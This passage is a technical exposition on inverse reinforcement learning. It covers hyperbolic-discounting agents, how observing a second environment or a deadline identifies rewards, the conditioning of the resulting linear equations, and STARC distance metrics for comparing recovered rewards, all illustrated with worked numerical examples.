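Some agents have no single discount factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* uses gym membership to show how such an agent can change its mind. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 in advance, but once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

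A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. The paper defines a Boltzmann version of each by applying the softmax to the corresponding Q-values.

All three leave the reward too ambiguous to transfer to a different form of discounting. In any environment with bounded episodes where the agent has some control over the next state, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's weight on a reward one step ahead, relative to an immediate one, equals γ (Theorem 9). This happens, for example, when k = 1/9 and γ = 0.9. Such an agent would behave exactly like the Boltzmann-rational agent in the small environment, where no reward is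 more than one step away. Two steps ahead, its weight is 0.818 and the exponential weight is 0.81, so the ambiguity can return in longer episodes (Theorem 8).

### What a second environment adds

The same differences between environments that make transfer risky also make a second set of demonstrations informative. Suppose that the agent keeps the same reward r(s,a) in a second environment, and mark everything that belongs to that environment with a tilde. The hard-max inversion must give the same reward in both:

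v(s) + A*(s,a) − γE[v(s')] = ṽ(s) + Ã*(s,a) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')].

Moving the unknown values to the left gives one linear equation for each state and action:

v(s) − γE[v(s')] − ṽ(s) + γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] = Ã*(s,a) − A*(s,a).

Let the second environment be the one with L and R swapped. The agent now chooses R with probability 0.545, so its advantages at s0 are −0.18 for L and 0 for R. The agent's preferences at x and y haven't changed, and both actions there end the episode, so ṽ(x) = v(x) and ṽ(y) = v(y). The two equations at s0 are

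L: v(s0) − ṽ(s0) − 0.9 [v(x) − v(y)] = −0.18

R: v(s0) − ṽ(s0) + 0.9 [v(x) − v(y)] = 0.18.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the correct difference, v(x) − v(y) = 0.2. This rules out the v = 0 reward, which gives a difference of 0, and the reward from the wrong anchor, which gives 1. It also shows that L and R have equal rewards.

The equations can also have no solution. In this example, they have one only if the gap between the two actions at y is 4.8 in both environments and the two actions at x stay tied. A clear departure from either condition would mean that the reward changed or that the behavioural model is wrong.

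The common level of the rewards at s0 and the common level of the rewards at x and y are still undetermined. Every episode has exactly one step of each kind, so neither level affects any choice. A third environment in which R ends the episode at once would determine the second level, leaving only the level at s0 unknown. The agent would then compare a reward of 0 for R with a value of 0.9 for L, which still leads to x. Since L and R have equal rewards, we could infer from its choices that v(x) = 1, and therefore that v(y) = 0.8.

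### Why the conditions for soft-optimal agents carry over

Cao and colleagues studied the same equations for soft-optimal agents. The unknowns have the same coefficients, and only the known right-hand side differs, with (1/β) log [π̃(a|s)/π(a|s)] in place of the difference in advantages. (Their printed equation 9 is missing a tilde on the second v(s').)

Whether a linear system has at most one solution depends only on the coefficients. Any two solutions differ by a solution w, w̃ of the system with zeros on the right:

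w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces at least one of w and w̃ to be constant. They prove that two such environments determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both. The condition involves only transition probabilities and discount factors, so it also applies to Boltzmann-rational agents. The right-hand side still determines whether a solution exists and which reward it gives, so an observer must use the formula for the kind of agent being observed.

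In a continuing task (one without terminal states), the unknown constant can never be removed, because adding c to every reward is potential shaping for any transition probabilities and discount factor. In the equation above, the constant corresponds to w = c/(1 − γ) and w̃ = c/(1 − γ̃). It is harmless if the new task is also continuing, but not if the agent can end an episode early. Terminal states remove the ambiguity because their reward is zero by definition, which is why letting R end the episode was informative.

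Even when the equations have a unique solution, they can be very sensitive to sampling error. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the system is. In the example, suppose that the observer has 1,000 visits to s0 in each environment and knows the choices at x and y exactly. The standard error of the estimate of v(x) − v(y) is then:

| Second environment | Standard error |
|---|---|
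| L and R swapped | 0.05 |
| γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.22 |
| γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 | about 9 |

In theory, all three determine the difference of 0.2. In practice, only the swap comes close with this much data.

A deadline can replace a second environment in identifying the reward. An agent with a fixed number of steps left behaves differently as the deadline approaches, even if its reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues show that a soft-optimal agent's changing policy determines the reward up to a constant if the final reward is known, all states can be reached in the same number of steps, and different action sequences lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. Their proof uses only the policy's log-probabilities, which equal Q minus V, so it also works with advantages in their place.

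For rewards that depend on the next state, observing a second environment partly solves the problem described by Theorem 4.2. Suppose that the blunder's true reward is −2 in t1 and −6 in t2. If the probabilities of t1 and t2 are 0.6 and 0.4 in the second environment, the blunder's average reward rises from −4 to −3.6, and the gap at y shrinks from 4.8 to 4.4. An observer who knows that action 1 has a reward of 0.8 can calculate both averages from the gaps, and then use them to find the blunder's rewards in t1 and t2.

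### Comparing two recovered rewards

The numerical difference between two recovered rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. The v = 0 reward and the true reward differ by up to 1 for a single action, yet they rank all policies identically in the original environment. A reward with tiny values and its negative are almost equal, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

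Skalse and Abate's solution is a family of distance measures called STARC metrics, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. The first step converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for every member of its class. One way is to choose any fixed policy π, calculate its state values V_π under the reward, and take

E[R(s,a,s') − V_π(s) + γV_π(s')].

This is the advantage of each action under π. The second step divides this standard form by its length, such as the square root of the sum of squares, so that scale doesn't matter. If the standard form is zero, it stays as it is. The last step measures the distance between the two results. Half the Euclidean distance is a number between 0 and 1.

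If π chooses uniformly at random, the standard forms in the example, before dividing by length, are:

| State | Action | Both rewards, original environment | True reward, after the swap | v = 0 reward, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | L | 1.17 | −1.17 | −0.99 |
| s0 | R | −1.17 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| x | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| y | 2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

The first numerical column is also the minimum-norm reward that Inverse Action-value Iteration finds. The distance between the two rewards is 0 in the original environment and 0.031 after the swap. Any two rewards recovered exactly from the same policy have a distance of 0 in the environment they came from, so a distance of 0 there can't show whether either is correct. To judge whether they are interchangeable in a new environment, the observer has to compute their standard forms with that environment's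 transition probabilities and discount factor.

A distance of 0.031 is reasonably small even though the two rewards disagree about the best action at s0, because choosing L lowers the return by 0.18, which is 4% of the 4.5 range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given environment, the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, as a share of this range, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. A small distance therefore limits the loss but doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with theirs to within constant factors.

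The length of the standard form is worth checking before dividing by it. If it is no larger than the sampling error, dividing mostly magnifies noise, and the distance means little. Skalse and Abate find that requiring a minimum size for the raw reward doesn't solve the problem of near-zero rewards, because a large shaping term can make a reward look large even when it has almost no effect on behaviour.
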